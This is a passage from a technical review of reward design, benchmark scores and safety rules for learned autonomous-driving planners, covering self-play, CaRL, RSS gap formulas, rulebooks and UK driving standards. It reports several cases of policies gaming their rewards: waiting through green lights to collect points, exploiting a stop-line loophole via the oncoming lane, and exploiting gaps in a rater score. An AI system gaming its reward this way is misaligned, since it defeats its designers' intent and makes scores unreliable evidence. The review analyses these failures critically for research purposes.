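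The policy still learned most of its driving behavior from imitation. The reward has no term for progress, so a parked car with enough space around it gets the highest possible return. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) point out in *CaRL* that the policy moves only because it also copies humans and because replayed traffic runs into a car that stands still. The reward also leaves out traffic lights and comfort. Without imitation, the policy swerved and accelerated abruptly.

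Lu, Fu and colleagues also sorted 80 failures by cause, 40 each from MGAIL and BC-SAC. MGAIL clipped something in 16 cases and left the road in 8, compared with 8 and 2 for BC-SAC. In 15 of BC-SAC's failures, the car left the human driver's path and was then hit by a replayed vehicle. Some of these collisions would not happen in real traffic, where the other driver could brake.

This approach makes the reward much easier to write, because the designer has to name only a few outcomes to avoid. IGDrivSim likewise gives a one-point penalty for collisions and leaving the road. The designer still has to set $\lambda$, which controls how far the policy may depart from human habits to avoid a collision. The size of a progress reward also matters, because a small one made the car cover more ground with little loss of safety, but a large one made the driving worse.

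### Learning to drive without human examples

Self-play trains a driving policy without human demonstrations. One policy controls every car in simulated traffic and is trained to maximise each car's own reward. *TerraZero* (2026) explains that the traffic becomes more competent as the policy improves, so the situations get harder without anyone designing them.

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, trained a driving policy through self-play over 1.6 billion kilometres. Their simulator, GIGAFLOW, produces 42 years of driving per hour on a single computer with eight graphics processors. The policy used no human driving data, yet it beat the previous best results on three benchmarks. The paper reports an average of 17.5 years of continuous simulated driving between incidents. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* gives the equivalent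 distance as more than 3 million kilometres between collisions or departures from the road, though the traffic in that test consisted of copies of the same policy.

Two later projects adapted GIGAFLOW's reward and published their weights. The table shows the main terms from *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026).

| Event | Points when testing | Range of the weight in training |
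|---|---|---|
| Reaching the goal | +1 | Fixed |
| Collision | −3, and −0.1 for each m/s of speed | 0 to 3 (speed part fixed) |
| Leaving the road | −3 | 0 to 3 |
| Running a red light | −1 | 0 to 1 |
| Harsh acceleration or jerk | −0.05 per step for each limit exceeded | 0 to 0.05 |
| Moving along the lane at more than 2.5 m/s | +0.0025 per second | 0 to 0.005 |

The reward also includes small terms for facing along the lane and staying near its centre, and Knox and colleagues warned about rewarding habits like these.

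The ranges in the last column are there because each car draws its own weights at the start of an episode. Its reward is

$$R_i = \sum_j c_i^{\,j} R^{\,j}$$

where $R^j$ is the $j$-th term and $c_i^j$ is car $i$'s weight for it. The network receives these weights as an input, so a single policy learns to drive cautiously with some weights and recklessly with others. A careful car then gets practice with careless neighbours. After training, the developers pick one set of weights for the test.

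The method produces varied driving. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, the collision weight ranged from 0 to 1. Pairs in which both cars had a weight below 0.1 made up 1% of all pairs but 8% of collisions. At least one car with a weight below 0.1 was involved in 49% of collisions, compared with about 19% expected from random pairing.

Randomising the weights lets a designer compare many settings without retraining, but the designer still has to choose one. Jaeger and colleagues say that learning so many driving styles may also take more data. GIGAFLOW used about a trillion samples, while their own best policy reached a similar score on nuPlan (93.1 against 93.8) with a billion. The two used similar amounts of computation because GIGAFLOW's simulator is faster.

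Rowe and colleagues extended self-play to planners that use cameras, in three stages:

1. A small network learns by self-play. It receives the exact positions and speeds of nearby road users and trains for 25 billion steps, counting each car separately.
2. A camera planner learns from this network by DAgger for 150 million steps. It receives simplified images in which every vehicle is a plain box, and it controls the other vehicles as well as the ego vehicle.
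3. The developers retrain only the image-processing part, using real photographs paired with simplified images of the same scenes.

They tested the method on DrivoR, the planner that Löwens and colleagues had run on memories of other drives. A version that outputs a single path scored 33.2 on HUGSIM after self-play, compared with 20.7 after training on human paths. The full version, which chooses among 64 paths, scored 38.5 and 35.7, respectively. The single-path result is better evidence for self-play because the part of the full version that chooses a path was trained on the PDM Score.

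The self-play planner scored lower than the imitation-trained one in HUGSIM's most hostile scenarios, 21.6 against 32.5. Rowe and colleagues explain that the imitation-trained planner drives fast enough to outrun vehicles that are trying to hit it. Its collisions happened at an average speed of 5.3 m/s, compared with 2.0 m/s for the self-play planner. The self-play method still depends on human logs for starting positions, destinations and speed limits, though not for the paths the planner learns.

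### A reward with one main term

CaRL takes a different route. It trains a single car by reinforcement learning among other traffic instead of by self-play, and its reward at each step is

$$r_t = \text{RC}_t \prod_i p_{t,i} - T$$

$\text{RC}_t$ is the percentage of the route completed in that step. Each $p_{t,i}$ is a factor between 0 and 1 that falls below 1 when the car breaks a minor rule such as the speed limit. A collision or a red-light violation ends the drive and subtracts 1 point through $T$. Because a whole route is worth 100 points, a car can't collect points forever by circling or waiting.

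Roach, an older CARLA planner, uses a reward that gives points at every step for matching a target speed, which is zero at a red light. When Jaeger and colleagues trained policies with this reward, some learned to wait through green lights because they could collect more easy points when the light turned red again.

With 256 samples per training update, CaRL's simpler reward led to a Driving Score of 21, compared with 34 for Roach's. With 1,024 samples, CaRL's score rose to 38, while Roach's fell to 2 because the car stayed still on many routes. Training on 300 million samples raised CaRL's score to 64 on Longest6 v2, compared with 62 for an imitation-trained planner and 73 for a rule-based one. On nuPlan, CaRL scored 91.3 with replayed traffic and 90.6 with reactive traffic, better than any other purely learned planner in the comparison but slightly below the best rule-based one. All these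 planners received exact positions instead of camera images.

### Do these rewards prefer a crash to a parked car?

Knox and colleagues' test compares a drive that crashes halfway with a car that stays parked, and it is easy to run on the published weights. The figures below omit discounting and the smallest terms, and assume a crash at 10 m/s.

| Reward | Crash halfway | Parked | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
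| BC-SAC, without the imitation term | Below 0 | 0 | 0 at best |
| CaRL, in CARLA | 49 | 0 | 100 |
| Rowe and colleagues, test weights | −4 | 0 | 1 |

CaRL's reward fails the test because a car that completes just over 1% of its route before crashing scores higher than a parked one, so driving scores better than staying parked at almost any crash rate. Jaeger and colleagues kept the crash penalty small on purpose, because a larger one would punish a policy early in training for starting to drive. Knox and colleagues had tried to answer this objection to realistic penalties.

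Rowe and colleagues' reward can make driving better than parking, but it is very lenient about crashes. Driving and parking have the same average return when the car arrives four times for every crash. A drive lasts at most 20 seconds, or 200 metres at 10 m/s, so the break-even point is one crash every 900 metres. BC-SAC's reward never makes driving better than parking, however rarely the car crashes.

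### How much does the reward matter, then?

These results weaken the claim that a badly specified reward is what prevents good driving. GIGAFLOW's policy did very well with a weighted sum of familiar terms, and CaRL did well with a reward that scores a car that crashes higher than one that stays parked. This is probably because arriving without a collision earns the most under either reward. Once a policy can do that nearly every time, it rarely has to choose between a crash and a delay, so the exact penalty matters little.

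*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* supports this explanation. Cars with a very low penalty for hitting the road border hit it more often, but raising the penalty weight above about 0.25 made no difference. The project also shows that performance depends heavily on things other than the reward. Its reward terms closely followed GIGAFLOW's, but its two networks were a tenth of the size, were trained on far less driving and had never driven on CARLA's maps. They scored 30 and 29 on a CARLA benchmark where GIGAFLOW scored 93.

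However, these simulators give policies the position of every road user. A real car cannot see behind a parked van, so it runs some risk at any speed, and the reward determines how much it slows down. Rowe and colleagues' discount takes about 0.1% off the value of the goal for every 0.3 seconds of delay, while a crash at 10 m/s scores 5 points less than arriving. Those weights justify a delay of only about 1.5 seconds to avoid a 1-in-1,000 chance of such a crash. Most people would want the car to wait longer. More training would not fix this, because a better-trained policy would follow the same trade-off more closely.

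Traffic law and courtesy are a further problem. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* reviews 110 traffic-light violations. In about 84% of them, the car had already crossed the stop line when the light turned red. The CARLA benchmark penalises this, but the training reward did not. In the remaining 16%, the car drove through the oncoming lane to get around the stop line, which covered only the car's own lane. The training reward penalised only crossing the line. GIGAFLOW seems to have used a similar rule and had very few such violations, so the loophole does not always lead to bad driving.

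The same developers staged 63 encounters between a car on a main road and one on a side road that should give way. There were no collisions, but the car with priority gave way in 59% of them. Hiding the give-way lines from the policy changed its behaviour in only one encounter. The cars had learned to avoid each other without learning which should go first. This works when every car runs the same policy, but a human driver on the main road would expect the other car to wait. The developers had no reward for giving way because they could not find a general rule for detecting it.

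*SPACeR* (2025) raises the same concern about coordinating with people and adds a reward for driving like a learned model of human drivers. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) combines self-play with a small amount of human driving data. Both return to imitation to learn conventions that nobody has managed to write down.

### Inferring a reward from people

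Inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward under which recorded driving would be the best choice. If it worked perfectly, nobody would have to write the reward by hand.

Many rewards fit the same recordings, a difficulty Ng and Russell described in 2000. A reward of zero for everything fits any driving, since it makes no choice better than another. Doubling every reward leaves the best policies unchanged, and so does adding any of the safe shaping terms described earlier.

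Those alternatives are mostly harmless, but others would lead to different driving in new situations. Suppose a driver waits five seconds for a cyclist, when squeezing past would have carried a 1-in-1,000 chance of a collision. If the driver was weighing only delay against risk, they must consider a collision worse than 5,000 seconds of delay, but they could consider it as bad as two hours of delay or a hundred years. That one choice would rule out Rowe and colleagues' weights, which treat a crash as equivalent to about 25 minutes of delay, but countless other weights would still fit.

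To narrow the range, the learner also needs cases where drivers accepted a risk, and an estimate of how large they thought the risk was. It must also assume that the drivers chose well, because a driver who passes too close to a cyclist may value time highly or have misjudged the gap.

MGAIL, the stronger imitation method in the BC-SAC comparison, avoids identifying the true reward. Methods of this kind train a second network to distinguish the policy's driving from human driving, and reward the policy when that network classifies its driving as human. The policy trains in simulation, which helps with compounding error, and MGAIL failed less often than behaviour cloning. But a scrape during an otherwise human-looking drive reduces its reward only slightly, which may be why it clipped other objects so often.

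Another option is to ask people which of two paths they prefer. In direct preference optimisation, the policy learns from such pairs without a separate reward. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* gives the loss for a preferred path $y^w$ and a rejected path $y^l$ as

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^w)}{\pi_0(y^w)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^l)}{\pi_0(y^l)}\right]\right)$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the policy before this training, $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the update. The loss falls as training makes the preferred path more likely relative to the rejected one.

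People find it easier to compare driving choices than to write a reward formula, but a comparison shows only which option they prefer, not by how much. A rater who prefers waiting over a scrape gives the same kind of label as one who prefers waiting over a fatal crash. DriveCritic trains a vision-language model (a network that takes both images and text) on pairwise human preferences, while DriveDPO builds its pairs from similarity to human driving and rule-based safety scores.

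*DriveReward* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) also uses a vision-language model as a reward. The model receives a front camera image, the car's speed, a navigation command and a proposed path, then outputs an explanation and a set of scores. Such a model can score paths without a map or labelled road users, so it could in principle learn from far more recordings than a formula can handle.

DriveReward's training labels come from automated sources, not human raters. NAVSIM's formula, the PDM Score, provides the scores for collisions, road limits, near misses, progress and comfort, so any faults in that formula also affect those labels. A rule checks whether the path ends close enough to the human driver's, and a larger AI model judges whether the path obeys red lights and solid lines. DriveReward therefore learns to estimate from an image how well a path meets existing definitions of good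 driving.

The reward model also makes mistakes. On 5,000 test samples, it agreed with the labels 80.6% of the time on collisions and 81.2% on staying on the road. Its 97.6% score on legality measures agreement with the larger AI model. Training with the reward model still raised the PDM Score of the planner DiffusionDriveV2 from 89.1 to 90.7. A reward that is wrong about one collision label in five can help on average, but a policy may learn to favour the paths that the reward misjudges.

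### Training on the benchmark's own score

Many developers now use a benchmark score instead of a separate reward for post-training, the further training of a policy that has already learned by imitation. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* lists the PDM Score and its extended version as common choices. CaRL comes close to this approach, since its designers wanted the best policy under their reward to also be the best under the Driving Score.

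For the planner AutoVLA, reinforcement learning on Waymo's WOD-E2E benchmark used a reward based on displacement error, which mostly repeats the aim of imitation. Poutine, another planner for the benchmark, used the Rater Feedback Score as its reward. Under that score, a safe plan that differs from the human driver's can earn full marks if a rater gave a similar path 10 points.

The two planners also differ in design and training data, so their results cannot isolate the effect of the reward. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) provide a more controlled test in *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning*. They retrained AutoVLA and three other planners on the same Waymo data, gave them all a reward based on the rater score, and compared them with their own method, DIAL. They used 338 of the 438 rated sequences for training with the reward and held out the other 100.

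| Planner | Held-out score before | Held-out score after | All 438 before | All 438 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAM-Flow | 5.55 | 5.63 | 5.76 | 6.11 |
| Curious-VLA | 5.81 | 5.95 | 5.83 | 7.16 |
| AutoVLA | 6.74 | 6.79 | 6.81 | 6.78 |
| ReCogDrive | 7.40 | 7.71 | 7.24 | 7.54 |
| DIAL | 7.70 | 8.21 | 7.37 | 8.63 |

AutoVLA gained only 0.04 points from a reward that raters had helped to define. Lu, Huang and colleagues attribute such small gains to a lack of variety in the paths the planner proposes. For each scene, the planner proposes several paths, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. If every path is a slight variation on the same manoeuvre, their scores are nearly equal and the planner learns little. DIAL therefore proposes two paths for each of eight manoeuvres, such as turning left, changing lanes and braking. When all 16 paths for a scene came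 from a single manoeuvre, the best held-out score was 7.99.

### Two gaps in the rater score

Lu, Huang and colleagues found two ways for a policy to gain points without driving better. One is that the Rater Feedback Score checks a plan only at 3 and 5 seconds, so the plan can stray at other times without losing points. They added checks at 1, 2 and 4 seconds to the training reward.

The score also uses only the graded path that gives the best result, so a policy can learn to aim for whichever well-graded path is easiest to match in the training scenes. They replaced the maximum with a weighted sum over the graded paths:

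$$\tilde R_a=\sum_p \frac{e^{\tau y_p}}{\sum_q e^{\tau y_q}}\;y_p\,d_{p,a}$$

Here $y_p$ is the raters' grade for path $p$, and $d_{p,a}$ is 1 if the plan is close to that path at time $a$ and falls towards 0 as the plan gets further from it. The constant $\tau$ controls how much more weight the paths with the best grades get. The weights depend only on the grades, so the policy cannot change them by moving towards a particular path.

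Suppose the three paths have grades of 10, 8 and 4, and lie far apart. Under the original score, a plan gets 10 for matching the first path and 8 for matching the second. With $\tau$ at 0.3, the value in DIAL's main version, it gets 5.8 for matching the first and 2.6 for matching the second, less than half as much.

DIAL reached 7.99 on the held-out sequences with the original score as the reward, and 8.21 with both changes. Adding the extra times alone gave 7.97, so the gain seems to come from the weighted sum. But all of these results use the standard score, which leaves out the extra times, so they can't show whether the paths became more sensible in between.

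### Why the score stops being independent evidence

A high benchmark score is some evidence of good driving if the planner was never trained on that score. After such training, a rise in the score may mean that the planner drives better or that it has learned to exploit a gap in the scoring formula, which would be another example of Goodhart's law.

Testing on held-out scenes reveals part of the problem. Curious-VLA gained 1.33 points on the full set of 438 sequences, most of which it had trained on, but only 0.15 on the held-out ones. In one variant of DIAL, the training score kept rising while the held-out score fell. Lu, Huang and colleagues chose the version of each planner with the highest held-out score, so all the "after" figures in that column are slightly inflated.

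But testing on new scenes cannot reveal a gap in the formula, because the same formula scores them. A planner that wanders between 3 and 5 seconds will not be penalized for it in any scene, so finding that kind of fault requires a different measure.

In Rowe and colleagues' results, a version of DrivoR trained with extra simulated data, which its developers had selected for high extended PDM Scores, scored 54.7 on NAVSIM's hardest test, while the self-play version scored 50.1. On HUGSIM, the self-play version scored slightly higher, at 38.5 to 38.1. The extra data improved DrivoR on both benchmarks, so the planner had learned something useful, but its lead over the self-play version disappeared outside the benchmark whose score had guided the data selection. Even HUGSIM is only partly independent of that benchmark, because its formula includes the PDM Score's terms for collisions, road limits,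 near misses and comfort.

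## Which safety constraints must a benchmark respect?

Some safety constraints limit how researchers may test a driving policy, because people on public roads have not agreed to take part in an experiment. Others belong in the benchmark's score, which should not reward a plan for being fast if it is dangerous or illegal.

### Testing without endangering people

Reinforcement learning requires a policy to experiment. A policy that makes ten decisions a second and experiments on only one in a thousand still experiments every 100 seconds on average, and on a street one bad action could kill someone. A policy trained only by imitation doesn't experiment on purpose, but its errors can compound and take it into situations its training data didn't cover, so its behavior on a first real drive is also untested.

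Benchmark designers therefore rely on recorded drives and simulation. Guan and colleagues list real-world driving as another method of evaluation, but nuScenes, nuPlan, NAVSIM, WOD-E2E and Bench2Drive do not use it.

Simulation cannot fully replace road testing. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) points out that checking a simulator against reality for one policy does not validate it for another. A simulator may predict a cautious policy's crash rate very well but fail on a new policy that occasionally does something odd. If the odd action confuses human drivers and the simulated drivers don't react in the same way, the simulator will miss the resulting crashes.

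Testing eventually requires a real car on the road, usually with a trained safety driver. In Great Britain, developers can run trials under a government code of practice, which requires a driver or operator who is ready to take over. UK Government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on safety principles, also mentions driverless pilots. A safety driver makes the test safer but harder to interpret. At 20 m/s, the car travels 20 metres during one second of hesitation, so the driver has to take over early, and the test then can't show whether the policy would have recovered by itself.

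### The people in the recordings

Recorded drives put nobody in danger, but they show passers-by who never agreed to appear in a dataset. nuScenes used software to find and blur faces and number plates. Blurring protects privacy, but it also hides where a pedestrian is looking, which drivers often use to judge whether the pedestrian will step out.

Xu and colleagues replaced city names in WOD-E2E with letters for confidentiality. This makes it harder to check a plan against local traffic laws, such as those on turning right at a red light.

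Licences also limit what developers may do with a trained policy. nuScenes is free only for non-commercial use. Waymo's licence for its open data has the same limit and also forbids using the data to operate vehicles. A company that wants to put a planner on the road may therefore have to retrain it on other recordings, and the public benchmark score is then only indirect evidence about the retrained planner.

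### One cyclist, four kinds of score

Suppose a car catches up with a cyclist riding at 4 m/s. A solid line separates the car's lane from the oncoming lane, which is empty. The designers want a gap of at least 1.5 metres when passing, and the car has three possible plans:

| Plan | Missing gap | Time over the line | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait behind the cyclist | 0 m | 0 s | 25 s |
| Squeeze past inside the lane | 1 m | 0 s | 0 s |
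| Cross the line and pass | 0 m | 4 s | 0 s |

A score can combine these three columns in several ways. The next table shows which plan each method prefers.

| Method | Setting | Best plan |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 10 points per metre of missing gap, 3 per second over the line, 1 per second of delay | Squeeze past |
| Weighted sum | 20 points per metre, the rest unchanged | Cross the line |
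| Gate | Zero for crossing the line, otherwise only delay counts | Squeeze past |
| Constraints | No missing gap and no time over the line | Wait |
| Constraints | No missing gap and up to 5 s over the line | Cross the line |
| Ordered rules | Gap first, then line, then delay | Wait |
| Ordered rules | Gap first, then delay, then line | Cross the line |

What the car should do can depend on a method's settings as well as on the choice of method. Methods differ in how easy it is to see the judgement behind a setting and in how well that setting carries over to other scenes.

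In a weighted sum with the first set of weights, squeezing past gets 10 penalty points, crossing the line 12 and waiting 25. Doubling the penalty for too small a gap gives crossing the lowest total. But if the car meets a group of cyclists and needs 9 seconds over the line to pass them, crossing gets 27 points, and squeezing past has the lowest total again, at 20. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) list this dependence on the scene among the main drawbacks of weights in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*.

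They also note that some compromises can never be selected by minimizing a weighted sum of rule violations. Suppose three plans break two rules by 0 and 10, by 10 and 0, and by 6 and 6. Whatever positive weights the designer chooses, at least one of the first two plans has a lower weighted sum than the third.

A **gate** multiplies the score by zero when a plan breaks a rule, as the PDM Score does for serious collisions. In the example, a gate against crossing the line rules out the safer way of passing, so the car squeezes past the cyclist instead. NAVSIM's extended score similarly has a gate on driving direction, so overtaking at 10 m/s in the oncoming lane scores zero unless the human driver failed the same check. A gate also treats everything it rejects as equally bad. If a tree falls across the lane, hitting it and crossing the line to drive around it both score zero.

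**Constrained optimisation.** Here the designer sets a limit for each rule instead of a price:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t C_i(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d_i\quad\text{for each rule } i$$

$R$ is the reward, such as a reward for progress, $C_i$ is the cost of breaking rule $i$, and $d_i$ is the limit on that cost on average. A common training method gives each rule a weight, raises the weight while the policy exceeds the limit, and lowers it once the policy is back within the limit. The limits therefore determine the weights, and they are easier to discuss in public than how heavily a crash should count against the reward.

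However, the limits apply to averages, so a policy may break a rule badly on one drive if it complies on enough others. The method also does not specify what to do when every available plan exceeds a limit, as when a crash has become unavoidable.

A leaderboard could use the same idea by ranking only planners whose failure rate is below a limit, and ranking those on progress. If the limit were 1% of scenes, the standard version of FPD-Drive would not qualify because it failed in 1.35%, although it outscores the human drivers on NAVSIM.

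**Ordered rules.** *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky et al., 2019) describes the method nuTonomy used in its self-driving cars. Each rule is a function that measures how badly a drive breaks it, with zero for full compliance. A rulebook ranks the rules by priority. If the ranking is complete, the planner compares two plans on the top rule and moves to the next one only if they tie.

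Designers can also leave two rules unranked. Some pairs of plans then have no defined order, and each manufacturer can choose between them. A national regulator could rank the safety rules and leave the rest unranked.

Each rule measures how badly it is violated, so a rulebook can still rank the options when all of them are bad. Censi and colleagues suggest measuring a collision with a person by the energy transferred to the body, so that a car that cannot avoid the collision will still brake as hard as it can.

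The problem with strict ranking is that no amount of a lower-ranked good can outweigh a higher-ranked rule. If staying behind the line ranks above avoiding delay, the car will follow the cyclist for 10 kilometres rather than cross it. Without a threshold in the gap rule, one more centimetre of space would justify any delay.

Halder and colleagues soften this by rounding each violation to a level, then pack the levels into one number with the most important rule in the leading digits. They use binary digits, but the idea also works with ten levels per rule. Suppose squeezing past has level 6 for the gap and 0 for the other two rules, which makes 600. Crossing might get 020 and waiting 005, so waiting wins with the lowest number. If plans have the same level on one rule, the next rule decides between them. The packed number is a weighted sum with weights of 100, 10 and 1, but it respects the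 ranking because no level can exceed 9.

### A formula for a safe gap

A rulebook says which rule comes first, but somebody still has to define what counts as a safe distance. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who worked at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed a definition called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). It formalises five common-sense rules:

1. Do not hit a car from behind.
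2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Do not insist on the right of way if others fail to give it.
4. Be careful where the view is limited.
5. Avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another one.

RSS aims to ensure that a car never causes a crash, provided that other road users stay within reasonable limits. This follows the legal duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. RSS does not promise that the car will never be in a crash, because a car boxed in on a busy motorway cannot avoid a neighbouring car that swerves into it.

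For a car following another in the same direction, the minimum gap is

$$d_{\min} = \max\left\{0,\ v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}\right\}$$

Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and $\rho$ is the rear car's reaction time. In the worst case, the rear car accelerates at $a$ until it reacts and then brakes at only $b_r$, while the front car brakes at $b_f$, the hardest braking the rule assumes.

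Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, the reaction time is 0.5 seconds, and $a$, $b_r$ and $b_f$ are 2, 4 and 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10.25 metres before it reacts and 55.1 metres while braking. The front car stops in 25 metres. The required gap is the difference, about 40 metres, or two seconds of driving at 20 m/s.

If the gap becomes too small, the rear car must start braking within its reaction time and continue until the gap is safe again. This rule provably prevents rear-end crashes. A crash can only happen after the gap has become unsafe, and when the gap first becomes unsafe, the rear car still has just enough room to respond, even in the worst case. It therefore stops in time or regains a safe gap, and the same reasoning applies the next time the gap becomes unsafe.

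NAVSIM's near-miss check, which assumes a constant speed and looks only 0.9 seconds ahead, is much more lenient. Two cars at the same speed aren't getting closer, so a planner can follow 5 metres behind another car at 20 m/s and pass the check, unless the car in front brakes in the recording.

RSS also covers cars driving towards each other, and *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) includes this case in its formal verification of the model. The gap must be long enough for both cars to react and stop. This rule helps define "empty" in the cyclist example. Suppose the car overtakes at 10 m/s while another approaches at 15 m/s, and they brake at 4 and 3 m/s² respectively. With the same reaction time and acceleration as before, the safe gap is about 71 metres. The cars also get 100 metres closer during the 4 seconds that the overtaking car spends over the line. The oncoming lane therefore has to be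 clear for about 170 metres before the car pulls out.

### Objections to the formula

The formula needs values that a car cannot know exactly, such as how hard the car in front can brake. If that car brakes harder than $b_f$, the guarantee fails. Setting $b_f$ very high doesn't help, because the car must then treat every vehicle ahead as if it could stop instantly, which would raise the gap in the example from 40 to 65 metres.

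Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reply that human drivers also make assumptions about others, and that regulators should set the values. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) adds that the values can follow local driving habits. But a looser value weakens the guarantee. Lowering $b_f$ from 8 to 6 m/s² cuts the required gap to 32 metres, and the proof then no longer covers a front car that brakes at 7 m/s².

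Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, found a case that the formula for the required gap misses. The formula compares only where the two cars come to rest, but a rear car with better brakes can hit the front car during braking even though its calculated stopping point is further back. In the example, the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car at no more than 4. The formula gives a required gap of zero, but the rear car gains nearly 2 metres on the front car before their speeds match. The original proof assumed that the front car brakes harder, and Koopman and colleagues added a second formula for when the rear car does.

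Weather is a bigger practical problem. Koopman and colleagues calculated the safe following gap for two cars at 25 m/s under a range of braking abilities. With good brakes on a good surface, the rear car needs about 40 metres. If it is on ice and the front car is not, it needs about 695 metres. Hills, bends and worn tyres also change the required gap. A single gap long enough to be safe in all conditions would make the car unusable on a dry road.

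One proposal is to divide driving conditions into many small regions, such as flat dry road or an icy hill, each with its own worst case. The car switches regions as the evidence changes. For example, near-freezing weather before a bridge would move it to a region that allows for ice. The car would also slow down sharply if a ball rolled into the street, because a child may follow, but it would not treat every parked car as if it hid a child, because that would stop traffic.

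This makes the formula usable, but the guarantee now depends on the car recognising its conditions correctly. Koopman and colleagues acknowledge that this can look like just moving the uncertainty, but argue that the move makes it easier to manage. Intel, which owned Mobileye, funded their work and employed one of them.

RSS can also sacrifice comfort and progress, according to *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022). One remedy is to let the car swerve as well as brake, so it can safely follow more closely. *Vision Zero* (2019) argues that accidents caused by bad decisions could disappear without slowing traffic if everyone complied with RSS. Not everyone will comply while people drive most cars, and a correct decision rule does not help a car that fails to detect a pedestrian.

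A planner's response to a small gap is a better basis for a benchmark score than the gap itself. Another car cutting in may make the gap unsafe through no fault of the planner, so the score should depend on whether the planner then brakes. The benchmark would also have to publish its values for braking and reaction time, since they determine which planners pass.

### When breaking a rule is right

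A driver may have to leave the road to avoid a crash. The PDM Score gives zero for leaving the road and for crashing, so it cannot rank the better choice higher, whereas a rulebook with collisions at the top can. The fifth RSS rule requires the driver to avoid the crash, provided that doing so does not cause another one. Xu and colleagues add that comfort should matter less than safety in an emergency, such as when a car must swerve around a falling scooter.

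Crossing a line to get around an obstruction is more common. In one of Censi and colleagues' experiments, a car had to pass a stationary vehicle. It crossed the line and left enough space when clearance ranked above lane keeping, but stayed in its lane and passed too close when the order was reversed. Halder and colleagues use a similar example with a broken-down vehicle, but add a rule that the car must eventually return to its lane, so the best path passes the vehicle and moves back.

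Designers could instead list every exception in advance, but Halder and colleagues consider this cumbersome and often unworkable. Some exceptions are also very specific. The Highway Code, Britain's official guide to the rules of the road, allows drivers to cross a solid white line to overtake a cyclist if it is safe and the cyclist is doing no more than 10 mph, or about 4.5 m/s. Crossing would be illegal if the cyclist were riding at 5 m/s, but it is legal in the example, so a benchmark that gives zero for every crossing is stricter than the law.

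The human filter in NAVSIM's extended score handles the case of the broken-down vehicle, but it also excuses careless driving. Under the British draft principles, by contrast, comparisons with human drivers, and data from them, should represent people who are unimpaired, paying attention and following the rules. A better filter would excuse a violation only if the violation helped the car follow a more important rule, regardless of what the human did.

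Fault is the hardest case, because avoiding blame and avoiding harm can require different actions. Censi and colleagues simulated a car travelling at 9.5 m/s when two vehicles appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, both moving slowly towards it. The car could not stop in time. When all collisions counted equally, it swerved into the oncoming lane, where it had more room to brake and would hit the other vehicle more slowly. When avoiding collisions that were its own fault took priority, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle on the wrong side of the road.

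The second ranking protects the manufacturer from liability but accepts a crash at higher speed. It also fits poorly with the British draft, which says a car should minimise the potential for harm when a risk arises. Assigning fault is still useful with replayed traffic, because that traffic cannot avoid the car. But a benchmark should separately report collisions that were not the planner's fault, because a planner that is often hit may be driving in a way that surprises people.

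Censi and colleagues argue that engineers should not settle such priorities alone, and that rankings involving safety and liability should be set by regulation after public debate. Their cars used about 15 rules. They estimated that covering all the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules, in roughly a dozen ranked groups.

### What the law requires

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle passes the self-driving test if its makers designed it to travel autonomously and it can do so safely and legally. In June 2026, the UK Government published ten draft principles for judging this. According to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, the consultation on them closed on 9 September.

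The draft sets the standard at a "careful and competent" human driver. This is higher than the average driver's standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or capable but careless. The Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform, had also put forward two other options, which were to match a human driver who does not cause an at-fault accident or to be safer than the average human driver. In an earlier consultation, 56% of respondents supported "competent and careful" and 39% opposed it. Some opponents wanted a more ambitious standard, while others doubted that automated vehicles could meet this one.

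The draft describes good driving in terms of behaviour and sets no numerical target. It covers control of the vehicle, hazards, traffic rules, other road users and road conditions. The agency that runs British driving tests has helped adapt its examiners' framework for automated vehicles. Waymo's Rater Feedback Score is the benchmark score most similar to this framework, because people deduct points for particular faults. But the raters judge only a five-second path, whereas an examiner sees a whole drive.

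Unlike the legal test, the other scores are averages, so good driving in one scene can make up for a crash in another. They also reward progress, which the draft principles don't mention, and leave out a lot of ordinary driving. For example, the draft says a vehicle should signal its intentions clearly, but none of the four scores measures whether the car uses its indicators.

Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the United Nations forum that harmonises vehicle rules adopted a regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) gives its number as 185. The regulation requires the system to be free of unreasonable risk and at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, which closely matches the British wording.

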